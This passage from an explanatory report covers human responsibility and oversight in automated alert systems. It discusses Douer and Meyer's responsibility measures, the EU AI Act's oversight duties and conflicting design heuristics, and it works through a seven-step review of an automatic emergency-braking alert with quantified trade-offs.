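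Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to a human. In their model, the human has evidence that the machine lacks, knows how accurate the machine is, and weighs both sources perfectly. The human's responsibility was below 20% when the machine's sensitivity (d′) was more than twice the human's, and close to zero when it was more than three times the human's. Even an ideal operator would thus have little influence, simply because the machine was much better.

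The human's influence also depends on whether the human and the machine's designers agree about how harmful each kind of error is. With a machine three times as sensitive as the human, the human's responsibility was below 10% when they agreed. It rose to between 40% and 50% when the human's decision threshold was more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's. An operator who thinks a wrong engagement is much worse than the designers thought has good reason to overrule even an accurate machine.

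The model leaves out time, so it gives the same score to a weapon that needs consent and one that fires unless vetoed. This is a serious omission for alerts, because when nobody answers, a system that needs consent does nothing, while one that acts unless vetoed goes ahead. The model also assumes that neither party's behaviour changes, whereas real operators learn and get tired. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* describes its analysis as an initial step towards measuring responsibility in real systems.

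A design with a low score can still be safe, but the organisation shouldn't count the person as much of a safeguard, or assume after an accident that she could have changed the outcome.

The score is an average over many future events, so it can't be used to determine who caused a particular accident. Douer and Meyer describe another measure for past events, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would have made a person's choice decisive. If three managers vote unanimously to keep a faulty alarm, one other vote would have to change before any manager's vote became decisive, so each is half responsible. If the vote is two to one, each of the two in the majority is fully responsible. This measure requires every choice to be known, so it is of little use to a designer who has to allow for chance.

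### How people judge their own responsibility

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether their model predicts what people do and how responsible they feel. In two laboratory experiments, participants classified items with help from a simple decision support system. The researchers compared the responsibility that the model predicted, the share that each participant's decisions actually contributed, and participants' ratings of their own responsibility.

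The predictions correlated strongly with both the measured contributions and the ratings, so people had a reasonable sense of how much they were contributing. The main exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better system to help them. They relied on it too little, and so took on more responsibility than was good for the result.

Telling operators that they are personally responsible for every decision might encourage them to check more carefully, but it might also encourage them to overrule a system that is better than they are. The experiments can't show which is more likely in a real workplace, where operators could lose their jobs over a mistake.

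### Blame and legal duties

An operator can get the blame for a failure she could barely control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator absorbs blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Douer and Meyer use the term for people whom designers keep in a system to deal with unexpected events, even when those people may be unable to do so.

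Misplaced blame is unfair and can leave the hazard in place. If a factory dismisses a worker for missing an alarm that gave her ten seconds to respond, her replacement will also have only ten seconds.

Some operators who are blamed for an accident did have a chance to prevent it, so a reviewer has to look at what each person could have done. The Patriot tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand is a mixed case. He could have ended the engagement, but his training had not prepared him for it.

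Accident records make operators look worse than they are. Pritchett points out that pilots are involved in every accident because they are on board, trying to fix whatever has gone wrong. According to Aerospace America, she said that there is a technical malfunction on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights, and pilots usually deal with it as part of their routine. An organisation that studies only accidents will miss these successes and may remove a human task that was preventing harm.

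Section 91.3 of the US federal aviation regulations makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and gives her final authority over it. This applies even to a remote pilot, however much of the flying is automated. The pilot's authority therefore matches her responsibility, but the rule can't ensure that she is able to use that authority in time.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals more with ability. It requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

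These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. Cars and aircraft mostly fall outside Article 14 because they have their own safety legislation.

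The American rule makes it easy to identify who is responsible for a flight, while the European one gives a reviewer more to check. Neither sets a minimum time for a human response, so a supplier could provide a stop button and good instructions and still leave an overseer one second to act. But Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, which gives a regulator grounds to object to a button that nobody could press in time.

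### Where design principles conflict

Published design principles are more detailed than these laws, but designers can't follow all of them at once. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) propose 14 heuristics for displays that help people and machines work together. They drew on 120 articles and revised the heuristics after 21 practitioners used them to evaluate technologies. They acknowledge that the heuristics still need testing in practice, so practitioners' approval is the main evidence so far.

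One heuristic ranks machines by how assertive they are. From least to most assertive, a machine can do nothing, display information neutrally, highlight what seems important, recommend something, interrupt until the user acknowledges it, block work until the user meets a condition, or take over. This scale suits alerts better than the ten levels of automation, where a chime ranks the same as no assistance. On the assertiveness scale, the chime counts as highlighting and the word "brake" on the windscreen counts as a recommendation. But the scale has no separate level for a machine that acts unless someone vetoes it.

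Jalaeian and colleagues advise designers to use assertive interventions sparingly, because a misleading intervention does more damage when it is strong. They also argue that automation should defer to people, because users are responsible for what the system does and so must be able to take full control. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX.

This repeats the argument for final human authority, which is strongest when people have time to use their control. On the motorway, giving the driver full control would satisfy the heuristic but leave her in charge of a stop she can't make in time.

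Another heuristic is that people should be able to do the task without the automation if necessary. This is sensible for a control room whose operators may have to take over for hours. Applied strictly, it would rule out automatic emergency braking, which exists because drivers sometimes can't brake in time.

Pritchett's wish for automation that recognises its limits also conflicts with one of the heuristics. Jalaeian and colleagues argue that a machine can't reliably detect when its model of the world is wrong. Both can be right about different failures. A car can detect that mud is blocking its radar and alert the driver, but it can't warn that it has mistaken a sign for a vehicle, because if it could distinguish them it would not have made the mistake.

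The table lists suggested ways to settle these and other conflicts. They follow from the evidence on particular alerts, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Principle | Conflicting principle | How to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Let people take full control | Prevent harm when people respond too late | The person decides if she has time to judge. If not, the machine acts briefly and its maker answers for the action. |
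| Interrupt people as little as possible | Make sure that people notice hazards | Interrupt only if a missed alert would do more harm than the interruptions. |
| Keep tasks within people's abilities | Automate what people can't do in time | Train people for the tasks that they may have to take over, and don't rely on them for the rest. |
| Explain each decision | Act immediately | Explain beforehand what triggers the action, and afterwards why it happened. |
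| Change authority with the situation | Make the machine predictable | Use few arrangements and announce every change. |
| Have the machine ask for help | Assume that it will miss some of its own mistakes | Let it ask, and also give people information that it hasn't used. |

### A short review procedure

A reviewer can check a proposed or existing alert in seven steps. A designer who changes the alert after any step should repeat the others, because giving the machine more authority can change the time available, the monitoring required and who is responsible.

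1. **Accuracy.** Estimate how many alerts are right and how many hazards produce none. Use the expected-value test to find out how much harm a false action may do.
2. **Time.** Measure the time from the alert to the last moment at which a response would help. Compare it with the time that slow responders need, not just the average.
3. **Reversibility.** List what a wrong action would change, who could undo it and how quickly. Note any harm that would remain.
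4. **Override.** Check that people can stop the machine in the time available, and that they have some way to tell when it is wrong. Otherwise, don't count the override as a safeguard.
5. **Defined response.** Name the person who responds, the action and a deputy, as in a review of plant alarms. Add any monitoring that results from a mismatch, and check that the person has time for all of her work together.
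6. **Responsibility.** For each likely failure, name who answers for it and check that they had the authority and ability to prevent it. If not, increase their ability and authority or move the responsibility to someone else, in writing.
7. **Testing with operators.** Try the alert with ordinary users who don't know when a fault will occur. Include false alerts, busy periods and cases in which the machine fails to act. Compare who the users think is in control with who actually is.

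A good result in one step doesn't always make up for a bad one in another. An accurate detector is no help if its only output is a message to someone who will read it too late. But an automatic hold that staff can cancel immediately may be acceptable even with a much less accurate detector, because mistaken holds do little lasting harm.

### Reviewing the braking alert

Suppose the motorway car sounds its chime half a second after the car ahead starts to brake. It then keeps collecting data and brakes fully just before the 1.5-second limit, unless the driver presses the accelerator. As before, the car prevents about 94 of 100 accidents over 10 million encounters, with about 9,900 false chimes and 99 false stops.

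| Check | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About half of the stops are right. If nobody responds to the chime in time, the brakes are worth having as long as an average false stop does less than about 95% as much harm as a crash. | Passes if road data confirm the figures |
| Time | The driver has one second after the chime and needs 1.5. The brakes need no response from her. | The chime fails by itself, and the brakes pass |
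| Reversibility | The brakes can release at once, but nobody can undo a collision from behind. | Passes only if such collisions are rare |
| Override | An attentive driver may be able to cancel a false stop. One looking at the back seat can't. | Not a dependable safeguard |
| Defined response | The driver has nothing to do while the car brakes. Afterwards she checks the traffic and drives on, or turns on the hazard lights if she can't. | Passes if the display makes this clear |
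| Responsibility | The manufacturer answers for the automatic stop, and the driver for how she drove before it. | Needs a written policy, and the law may differ |
| Testing | Staged emergencies have tested the detector but not how drivers react to the brakes. | Incomplete |

The driver still bears responsibility even though she couldn't respond to the chime, because she chose to follow at 45 metres and to turn towards the back seat, and she had the ability and authority to do otherwise. The manufacturer chose the detector, the threshold and the moment of braking, so it should be responsible for false stops, which don't depend on the driver's following distance. A lorry driver who hits the car after a false stop may share the responsibility if he was following too closely.

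Automatic braking also leaves the driver to monitor whether the system is on and whether dirt is blocking the radar. The car can reduce this work by testing itself at the start of each journey and showing a light if the system becomes unavailable. Designers shouldn't expect the driver to judge while driving whether the radar is classifying vehicles correctly, because she can't see how the software has classified them.

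The missing tests could change the design. Suppose one driver in ten in a simulator is startled by the brakes and presses the accelerator by mistake when emergency braking is needed, and suppose drivers correctly cancel half of the false stops. Over 10 million encounters, the override would then prevent about 50 false stops but allow about nine crashes. It would be a net benefit only if an average false stop did more than about 19% as much harm as a crash.

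Most false stops probably do much less harm than that, so this override would make the car more dangerous. The manufacturer could require a firmer or longer press on the accelerator and repeat the test. If the change cut mistaken cancellations to one in 100 and drivers still cancelled a quarter of the false stops, the override would prevent about 25 false stops for each crash it allowed. It would then be worth keeping if an average false stop did more than about 4% as much harm as a crash.
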